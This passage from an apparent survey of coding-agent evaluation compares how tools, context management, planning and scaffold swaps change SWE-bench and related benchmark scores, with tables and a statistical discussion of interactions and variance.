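Three models attempted each of 65 bug-fixing tasks ten times with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark designed to exclude leaked tasks.

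Resolve rates were similar for all six sets, but reliability differed. The table compares the plain command line with the simple tools using pass^9, the chance that nine attempts at a task all succeed.

| Model | pass^9, command line | pass^9, simple tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | +20% |

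Xu and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a 4.7-fold improvement, which is equivalent to going from about one reliably solved task to six, out of 65. With 30 attempts per task, the improvement was about threefold, so it is real but smaller than the headline figure.

The weakest model, Qwen, benefited most, probably because it made more errors in handling its environment. In the logs, it made about three such errors per run on the command line, while the other two models made about half an error or fewer. The simple tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The stronger models rarely made these mistakes. They tended to pack several operations into one shell command. The simple tools split that work into more steps, each of which sent the conversation to the model again, so the tools raised these models' costs while lowering Qwen's.

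The search tool shows how an evaluator can separate an ability from its presentation. Commercial code search tools often include an index that finds passages by meaning, so adding such a tool gives an agent new information as well as a new way to ask for it. Xu and colleagues left out the index and had a second copy of the model search with ordinary shell commands. All three models still read more of the relevant files (64% instead of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but they also read more irrelevant ones, and the final patches hardly became more varied.

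In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all of an agent's tools with a single one that runs Python and shell code. They compared this with the agent's normal tools and with a version limited to the shell and some file-reading tools. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 new computation tasks, such as data processing, three times in each condition. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the two alternatives.

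| Tasks | Agent | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. The only statistically significant differences in cost are the savings of 24.6% and 19.9%. Codex saved money on SWE-bench by combining several lookups in one script and printing less output. Claude Code had to write each edit as a Python script instead of calling its editing tool, and produced 40% more output tokens. Codex has no setting that turns off its editing tool, so for Codex the restriction was only an instruction.

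Removing every tool except code execution takes away very little in practice, because a model can search, read and edit files with a few lines of Python. This experiment therefore does not simply reverse Lin and colleagues' ban on execution. The stable success rates show that the agents managed equally well with or without special tools for the other steps. They are no evidence about the value of execution, because agents in all three conditions could run code.

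### Long runs in a small context window

How a scaffold handles context can matter a great deal, but mainly when space in the context window is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model anyone can download and run, in two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the control configuration, the model received the whole conversation at every step, and the run stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window.

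The other configuration changed three things:

- Once the prompt filled half the window, the scaffold shortened old tool results to their beginning and end. In one run it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The four newest results always stayed whole.
- A detector watched for repeated failures or long reading without an edit, and told the model to try something else.
- A few safeguards corrected or blocked commands that predictably cause trouble.

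Lewis tested both configurations at three window sizes. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Context window | Whole conversation | Managed context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +29 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +11 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −1 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks were solved only with managed context and five only without it. Each configuration ran only once per task, but such a lopsided split is very unlikely to be chance. However, if each repository counts as one observation instead of each task, the gain in solved tasks is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Three other models also solved more tasks with managed context in the small window, with gains ranging from nine tasks for Nemotron to 31 for Devstral.

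The managed runs lasted longer, with about twice as many model calls in the smallest window, largely because many control runs stopped when they ran out of context. This is a real benefit of the managed configuration, but it means the comparison doesn't hold the amount of work equal. The two configurations share most of their code but still differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from shorter tool results and how much from the detector or the safeguards. Lewis proposes testing the detector separately.

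A context window of 20,480 tokens is also unusually small. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit and the advantage disappeared. The choice between these two configurations would therefore probably not affect the Verified score of a model tested with a large context window.

### Planning and other parts

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small scaffold with a fixed loop and varied planning, the actions available to the model, and context management. Planning made weaker models more accurate. For stronger models, it mainly saved money and changed accuracy little. In the logs, planning affected when runs stopped, the choice of actions affected how much code the model wrote at a time, and context management made runs longer without changing much else.

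This agrees with the result for simple tools, where the weakest model also gained the most. Stronger models seem to do some of a scaffold's work themselves. Lewis's experiment shows a limit to this, since no model can use text that no longer fits in its context window.

Other experiments start with a bare scaffold and add parts. *Beyond the Model* (2026) does this on ProgramBench, where agents generate whole repositories. Structured tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.5. Specialized sub-agents, which take on parts of the job, added 5.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. The gains from tools are larger than any that Xu and colleagues found for bug fixing, perhaps because a model building a whole program has many more files to create and keep consistent.

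Changing one part of an agent can also lower its score. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment on Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that automatically improves a scaffold that starts with only a command line. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3, and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) by 2.2. The revised system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points.

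### Separating two causes with an intermediate condition

A single change to an agent can add several capabilities at once. A terminal, for example, lets an agent send any request to another program's API, but it also provides a shell and a place to store files. If an agent with a terminal scores higher than one without, any of these could be the reason.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business software platforms: ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support; GitLab, which hosts code; and ERPNext, which manages company records. One agent had a catalogue of ready-made tools for each platform, such as a tool that creates an incident report, and another had a terminal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the catalogue agent completed 32.9% of the tasks and the terminal agent completed 72.7%.

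To find out why, the team added an agent whose only tool sends any request to the platform's API and returns the answer. It had no shell or files.

| Agent | Any API request | Shell and files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of tools | No | No | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| One general request tool | Yes | No | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| Terminal | Yes | Yes | 72.7% | 78.7% |

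The general request tool closed the whole gap between the catalogue and the terminal for both models. For Sonnet, the 39.8-point gap split into 40.6 points for free-form API requests and −0.8 for the shell and files. The request tool cost $0.15 per task, against $0.56 for the terminal. Without the request tool's results, the gain could easily have been credited to the terminal.

The catalogue did worse partly because it had no tools for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. But even on the 444 tasks that every kind of agent could in principle complete, Sonnet scored 51.6% with the catalogue and 72.7% with the terminal. Bechard and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to rigid tools that let the agent fill in only some of the fields the platform accepts.

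Most of the tasks took only a few requests, so the shell had little chance to help. With a shell, an agent can save a large response to a file and filter it, or update dozens of records in one loop. The team expects these abilities to matter more in larger tasks. In software engineering, an agent also needs an execution environment to run the project's code, which a tool for API requests doesn't provide.

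Intermediate conditions could divide the SWE-bench gap in the same way. An evaluator could start with a single call on retrieved files, then supply the right files, then accept edited code instead of a patch, then let the model search and edit over many steps, and finally let it run code. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of the last change. Their agents could still search and edit over many steps when barred from running code, so the 1.25-point difference does not estimate the gap between API-only access and an agent.

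### Why part effects need not add up

Suppose a model's resolve rate depends on whether it can search the repository and whether it can run code:

| | Can't run code | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
| Only the retrieved files | 30% | 32% |
| Can search the repository | 50% | 60% |

The gap between the full agent and the bare model is 60 − 30 = 30 points. An evaluator who adds each ability separately to the bare model finds that search raises the score by 20 points and execution by 2, for a total of 22. An evaluator who removes each ability separately from the full agent finds that removing search lowers the score by 28 points and removing execution lowers it by 10, for a total of 38. Both evaluators have measured correctly, but neither total equals the gap.

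The reason is that running code helps little when the model doesn't have the faulty file, and more when it can go and find it. The interaction between the two abilities is

60 − 50 − 32 + 30 = 8 points

Adding search and execution separately to the bare model misses the 8 points they gain only together (20 + 2 + 8 = 30), and removing them separately from the full agent counts those points twice (28 + 10 − 8 = 30). An evaluator could split the 8 points equally and report 24 points for search and 6 for execution. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and its shares always add up to the total. But the 6 points don't predict the result of any actual change. Switching off execution in the full agent, for example, lowers the score by 10 points.

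*EngineAgent* (2026) provides a small real example of parts that depend on each other. The agent adapts software that runs language models to new hardware, and it completed nine of 12 tasks. It completed three without its index of the code, and five without its ready-made procedures for building and debugging. These losses of six and four tasks add up to ten, more than the nine tasks the full agent completed. With only 12 tasks the exact numbers mean little, but losses measured by removing one part at a time can clearly add up to more than the agent's full score.

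Parts can also substitute for each other. In Lewis's experiment, managed context added 29 tasks in the small window, and the large window added 59 tasks to the control configuration. Together they should have added 88, but they added only 58, from 43 to 101. Both solve the same problem of space, so either makes the other less useful. An evaluator who had removed managed context only in the large window would have concluded that it does nothing. (Lewis ran the window sizes at different times, so the figure of 59 is less certain than the 29.)

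Lin and colleagues removed code execution from agents that were otherwise complete, with strong models that could read the source and find the right file without it, so their estimate applies to that situation. Execution could help much more when a model has only one response, as in Lv and colleagues' study of office documents, where programs written in a single call often crashed.

Fully measuring how an agent's parts affect its score, alone and together, requires testing every combination of them, and each added part doubles the number of combinations. Two parts require four conditions and five require 32, each with enough tasks and reruns to detect differences of a few points.

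## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

In a scaffold swap, an evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks in a different scaffold. This measures what one scaffold adds over another. A comparison with API-only access measures what having any scaffold adds, which is a separate question:

effect of a swap = Y(m, agent, k) − Y(m, agent, k′)

effect of having scaffold k = Y(m, agent, k) − Y(m, API)

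If a model scores 40% through the API alone, 60% in one scaffold and 62% in another, switching scaffolds changes its score by 2 points, but using either scaffold adds at least 20. Even mini-SWE-agent gives a model a shell, program output and the chance to revise its work many times. So if a model does as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, that isn't evidence that it would do as well in a single API call.

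Swaps still bear on the API-only comparison, because they test whether "running as an agent" can count as a single treatment.

### Seven models in three scaffolds

The most careful swap study so far is Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran configurations unchanged to compare the effect of a swap with the ordinary variation between runs.

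The usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified were divided into two sets. All seven models attempted the hard set, which has the 45 tasks that annotators rated as more than an hour's work. Four models attempted the other 447 tasks. All runs were offline because agents with web access had often looked up the published fix.

The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each configuration solved. Several numbers in a cell are separate runs.

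| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three scaffolds scored highest on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code was 0.4 points above mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 above OpenCode, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A single run can easily mislead. With HY4-Preview, the best and worst scaffolds were five tasks apart in the first run, but all three solved 24 tasks in the second.

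Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. At the median, a rerun flipped 13% of the hard tasks, and a scaffold swap also flipped 13%. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold flipped 26%.

Equal flip rates don't by themselves show that two scaffolds are equally good. If b tasks pass only in the first run and c tasks pass only in the second, out of n, then

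flip rate = (b + c) / n

difference in score = (b − c) / n

A flip rate of 13% on 45 tasks is six tasks. The two scaffolds' scores are equal if each wins three of those tasks, and 13 points apart if one scaffold wins all six. So it matters whether the same scaffold wins a task again when the runs are repeated. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which a pair of scaffolds disagreed on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, which is about what chance would give. When they compared the two Qwen models the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These numbers are small, but the sets of edited files also differed more between models than between scaffolds. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs of one configuration scored 0.80, two scaffolds with one model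 scored 0.79, and two models in one scaffold scored 0.74.

The larger set allows tighter estimates. These are the differences in points:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

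For eight of the twelve differences, the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a large commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, differ by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The benchmark may explain some of this closeness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95% of the larger set in every scaffold, which leaves little room for a difference. Faulty or leaked tasks also tend to have the same outcome in any scaffold. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where its score was further from the ceiling. The intervals for those tasks exclude any difference above 2 points.

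Costs differed much more than solve rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, although Claude Code succeeded in only slightly more attempts (41 of 90, against 36). Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But the lighter scaffold isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task against Claude Code's 104, and cost slightly more.

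Liu and Han also altered Claude Code itself and ran it with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. The model solved 35 or 36 tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code unaltered. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 with a Claude Code release from a year earlier. The result without the shell is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that strong agents lose little on Verified when they can't run code. The old release cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default.

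### Cut-off responses and other exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 35 fewer tasks than Claude Code. Based on the logs, the likely cause is that OpenCode limits each response to about 32,000 tokens, and this model sometimes reasons for longer than that before it acts. When the limit cuts a response off, OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue, so the run ends. This happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent had not yet changed any files.

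Claude Code hit its own limit even more often, in 52 runs, but it then sent a message telling the model to continue. Only one of those runs ended at the limit, and 69% passed. Mini-SWE-agent never had the problem because the model's longest response there was about 13,000 tokens.

The 33 failures are almost as many as the 35 missing tasks, but OpenCode wouldn't have solved all of them. Its other runs passed about 76% of the time, and at that rate it would have recovered 25. Two experiments tested the explanation directly:

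- Liu and Han gave OpenCode Claude Code's message and repeated 41 tasks that it had failed after a cut-off response or without changing any file. The pass rate was 63.4% with the message and 58.5% without it.
- They raised the limit to about 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146.

Both changes helped a little, but neither improvement is statistically significant. In the first experiment, unaltered OpenCode passed more than half of the tasks it had failed before, so the cut-offs evidently affect different tasks in different runs. The explanation is plausible but probably doesn't account for the whole deficit.

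OpenCode's largest lead came with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, where OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs and mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This lead deserves more caution than the Qwen result. It is the largest of 21 differences on a set of only 45 tasks, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. On the larger set, the same model's scores in the two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other. Nobody has identified a mechanism for the lead.

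Because of the two exceptions, a buyer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would misjudge how it performs with the other. The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. Both rises are within ordinary variation.

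### Studies with larger spreads

Other swap studies report much bigger numbers. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose assistants, such as OpenClaw, on 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight groups of programming languages. These assistants can manage files, browse the web and answer messages, and their developers didn't design them for SWE-bench. Each one needs an adapter, which is software that passes it the task and collects its patch.

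OpenClaw running GLM 5.1 resolved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full adapter. (The first version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) The model and the scaffold were the same both times. The evaluation software could not apply 69% of the patches to the repository with the minimal adapter, compared with under 1.5% with the full one. The full adapter computes the patch from the edited files instead of relying on the agent's final message. About 63% of the patches that did apply under the minimal adapter passed. So most of the 52-point difference comes from how the evaluator collected the answers. Malformed patches cause the same problem for API-only access.

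With full adapters for everyone, real differences remain. The table shows the resolve rates for five of the seven scaffolds in the study.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% |

The five scaffolds rank in the same order with both models, unlike those Liu and Han tested. GenericAgent does consistently worse than the others. With GLM 5.1, it also spent only about a quarter as much as OpenClaw, so it may do less work per task.

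*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing documents against a policy, with credit for each completed part. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points. It scored 25.9 in the Goose scaffold and 34.3 in Nanobot, but between 58.3 and 65.1 in the other five.

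Yao and colleagues measure how well a model and a scaffold suit each other with an interaction residual:

residual = score of the pair − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

Kimi K3 averaged 66.0 across all scaffolds, Claude Code averaged 65.9 across all models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the effects of model and scaffold were additive, Kimi K3 would have scored about 67 in Claude Code. It scored 60.0, a residual of about −7.

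Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one shared scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by less than 0.15 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Much of the apparent fit between models and scaffolds therefore doesn't carry over to new tasks, at least in average scores.

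In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. The large scaffold effect that people often cite from this paper is in token use, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each scaffold had characteristic failures that were the same for both models. In Goose most failures were reasoning errors, in OpenHands the agent often verified its work badly or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode it tended to idle until time ran out.

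### Why the studies disagree

The score spread between scaffolds is smaller in the revised versions of Harness-Bench and Claw-SWE-Bench than in the first versions. Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 points between six scaffolds in Harness-Bench, averaged over its models. In the revised version, which has seven scaffolds, the spread is 6.6 points. In the first version of Claw-SWE-Bench, the spread between five scaffolds was 27.4 points with one model. In the revised version, the spread between seven scaffolds is 10.2 points with GLM 5.1.

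Part of what is left comes from comparing different statistics. A spread is the best score minus the worst, and it grows with the number of scaffolds even if they are all equally good. Suppose a score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what ten reruns of one configuration on Verified showed. Three identical scaffolds would then typically have a spread of 2.5 points, and seven a spread of 4. Yao and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a spread of 5 points in their study is hardly more than chance would produce, although a spread of 9.5 probably is more.

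The choice of scaffolds matters more. Liu and Han used three popular coding scaffolds that all work well. Studies with wide spreads usually include one or two that work badly, and dropping those brings the results close together. Dropping GenericAgent and a variant built from it reduces the spread with GLM 5.1 in Claw-SWE-Bench from 10.2 points to 4.4. Dropping Goose and Nanobot reduces the spread for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench from 39.2 points to 6.8. The effect is therefore mostly a difference between scaffolds that work with a given model and scaffolds that don't. The reduced spreads are not fair estimates of an average effect, because the worst performers were dropped after seeing the results.

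Weaker models are also more sensitive to the scaffold. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). In Claw-SWE-Bench, the gap between Hermes Agent and GenericAgent was 10 points for GLM 5.1 and 24 for the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) reports an extreme case from a single tax-accounting task. Claude Code and Codex scored zero with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while two other scaffolds scored slightly more than half the points with the same model. Both scaffolds tested with Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 100%.

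Finally, the tasks differ. Claude Code and OpenCode appear in both Liu and Han's study and Harness-Bench, and their average scores are close in both, with OpenCode 1.5 points ahead in Harness-Bench. But Qwen3.8-27B scored about 8 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code on bug fixing, and 3.4 points higher on general work. The releases and output limits may have differed as well, so the tasks may not fully explain the reversal. Still, it shows that specifying the model and the two scaffolds isn't enough to determine which scaffold is better.

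### The scaffold's share of the variance

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which covers Scale AI's second version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three publicly downloadable models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Each model attempted each task once per scaffold. The table shows the share of the 642 tasks that each combination of model and scaffold resolved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
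|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's scores hardly changed with the scaffold. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode, so its failure rate nearly doubled. As in the other studies, the weakest model was the most sensitive to the scaffold.

Dan and colleagues then split the variance of the individual outcomes, scoring each attempt 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. They describe the remaining 65% as variation from run to run, but with only one attempt per task and configuration, it also includes any effect of a scaffold or model suiting a particular task.

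A share of 0.3% is not necessarily negligible. Single outcomes are so noisy that almost any cause explains only a small share of their variance, even one that shifts scores by several points. The model's share is 2.65%, which corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the averages of Kimi K3 and Inkling, large enough to matter when choosing a model.

The model's share also depends heavily on which three models Dan and colleagues chose. The averages for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are less than one point apart, so nearly all of the model's share comes from Inkling. Without Inkling, the published scores give a share of about 0.06%. If a fourth model were added that solved half the tasks in every scaffold, the share would be about 26%. All three models ran at their highest thinking setting on a benchmark they had nearly solved, which leaves the scaffolds little room to differ as well.

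Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified makes a useful comparison. Their split leaves out single outcomes and uses only the average score of each configuration. Treating Dan and colleagues' table the same way gives these variances, in squared percentage points:

| Source of variance | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.6 | 14.7 |
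| Scaffolds | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Total | 19 | 18 |

The totals are almost the same, but the shares due to models and scaffolds are reversed because of what each team chose to test. Zhang and colleagues used models of similar ability and scaffolds of uneven ability, while Dan and colleagues used three working scaffolds and included one weaker model. Neither grid can show whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

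### Models trained for one scaffold

Training can tie a model to a particular scaffold, because developers train models on records of agent runs made in that scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built software that connects almost any model to a scaffold without altering the scaffold, and used it to run SWE-bench Verified on four models trained on such records. The table also includes the models their developers started from.

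| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

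SWE-Lego and the Nebius model were both trained on runs in OpenHands. The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score falls to 8.4% in OpenCode because the model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read, so in most runs the agent completes no actions.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training causes these losses, since the starting models vary less between scaffolds. They do vary less in percentage points, but they also had fewer points to lose. In relative terms, Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the Nebius model lost 59% and SERA-32B lost 51%. Some of each trained model's drop could also come from the change of evaluator, because the developers published the OpenHands scores of these models and Thangarajah and colleagues ran the rest themselves. The clearest case of harm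 is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the trained model did worse than the model it started from. In mini-SWE-agent, the same training raised the score by almost 30 points, more than it did in OpenHands.

In a second, better controlled experiment in the same paper, Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs of another model in Claude Code. They tested it in three scaffolds before and after the training.

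| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 10.0 points |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 1.6 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 3.8 points |

They stress that the model improved even in scaffolds it hadn't encountered in this training, and take this as a sign that it learned a general planning skill. But the gains outside Claude Code are small, and the one in OpenCode is within ordinary variation between runs. Most of what the model learned seems to help only in Claude Code. The model scored 3.2 points higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before the training, and 5.2 points lower afterwards.

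The argument that planning is the mechanism relies on a further test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan for each task and the untrained Qwen model carried it out in Claude Code. The score rose from 42.8% to 57.8%, which shows that a good plan helps. But Sonnet, the stronger model, could explore the repository for up to 500 turns before writing the plan, so it may have done much of the work of finding the bug. The test doesn't show that unfamiliar planning habits cause the losses when a trained model moves to another scaffold.

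### Developers' own scaffolds

Large developers don't publish how much of their training uses their own agent products, but they could easily be producing the same kind of fit. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found what they call a home-field advantage when they tested six models in their own scaffold and in the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the team's scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's, a gain of 20.5 points. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's.

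The comparison covers only ten scenarios, each a series of tasks such as building a game step by step, so a difference of 1.3 points is negligible. Claude's gain is much larger, and Anthropic's scaffold doesn't help every model. The other five gained an average of 1.8 points with it, and three of them scored lower. But GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points and MiniMax-M2 gained 8.6, though neither comes from Anthropic. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models may have trained them to work with Anthropic's scaffold. If so, a model's fit with a scaffold depends on which one its developer trained it to use, even if another company made that scaffold.

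Newer tests on coding tasks found no such advantage. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) has 53 tasks based on changes to SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. It tested its two best models in both mini-SWE-agent and their developers' own products, with three runs each. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same in Codex. The paper reports that DeepSWE, another benchmark, also found no advantage for developers' scaffolds.

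The table collects the comparisons for models in their developers' own scaffolds.

| Study | Model | Developer's scaffold | Other scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.3% | 50.8% (the team's own) | +20.5 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 57.4% (the team's own) | +1.3 |
| Williams and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 69.8% | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | −5.7 |
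| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | −1.9 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | +2.0 |
| Liu and Han, hard set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 48.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | −2.2 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8 | 70.8 (average of six) | −1.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is large. The other two GPT-5.6 models that Yao and colleagues tested also scored slightly lower in Codex than their average in the other scaffolds. However, on a small set of 26 tasks with images and other media, two of the three GPT-5.6 models scored highest in Codex.

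Older models seem to have depended more than newer ones on their developers' scaffolds. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex CLI. In the Center for AI Safety's runs, Codex CLI helped GPT-5 far more than it helped GPT-5.4. Developers may now train on a wider range of scaffolds, or newer models may adapt better to unfamiliar tools. The trend could also have other causes, because the benchmarks and the rival scaffolds changed over the same period. Newer models may still depend on their developers' scaffolds for some tasks, since GPT-5.4 did far better on CORE-Bench in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent.

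### A same-family comparison with the developer's agent

Many same-family comparisons set a model's API-only score beside its score in the developer's own product, such as Claude by API and Claude in Claude Code. If d is the developer's scaffold and g is a general one such as mini-SWE-agent, the gap has two parts:

Y(m, d) − Y(m, API) = [Y(m, d) − Y(m, g)] + [Y(m, g) − Y(m, API)]

The gap between a model's API score and its score in the developer's scaffold has two parts. One is what the model gains from an ordinary scaffold. The other is the extra effect of the developer's scaffold, which includes both its general quality and any fit with the model that training has created. Suppose a model scores 50% by API, 62% in mini-SWE-agent and 65% in the developer's product. Most decent scaffolds would probably provide 12 of the 15 points, and the other 3 are specific to this pairing of model and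 scaffold.

Using models from the same family, or even the same snapshot, can't remove the effect of such training, because the effect is in the model's weights. The training can also widen the gap by making a model worse at answering in the plain format, as happened to the 7B model in Shibaev and colleagues' study.

The problem is worse when the family match spans two snapshots, because the new one may have had agent training that the old one lacked. Thangarajah and colleagues' Qwen model supplies real numbers for this, with OpenCode in the place of the API. Someone who had only the old version's score in OpenCode (46.0%) and the trained version's score in Claude Code (52.8%) would find a gap of 6.8 points. There are two ways to split it:

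6.8 = 1.6 (training, measured in OpenCode) + 5.2 (scaffold, measured on the trained version)

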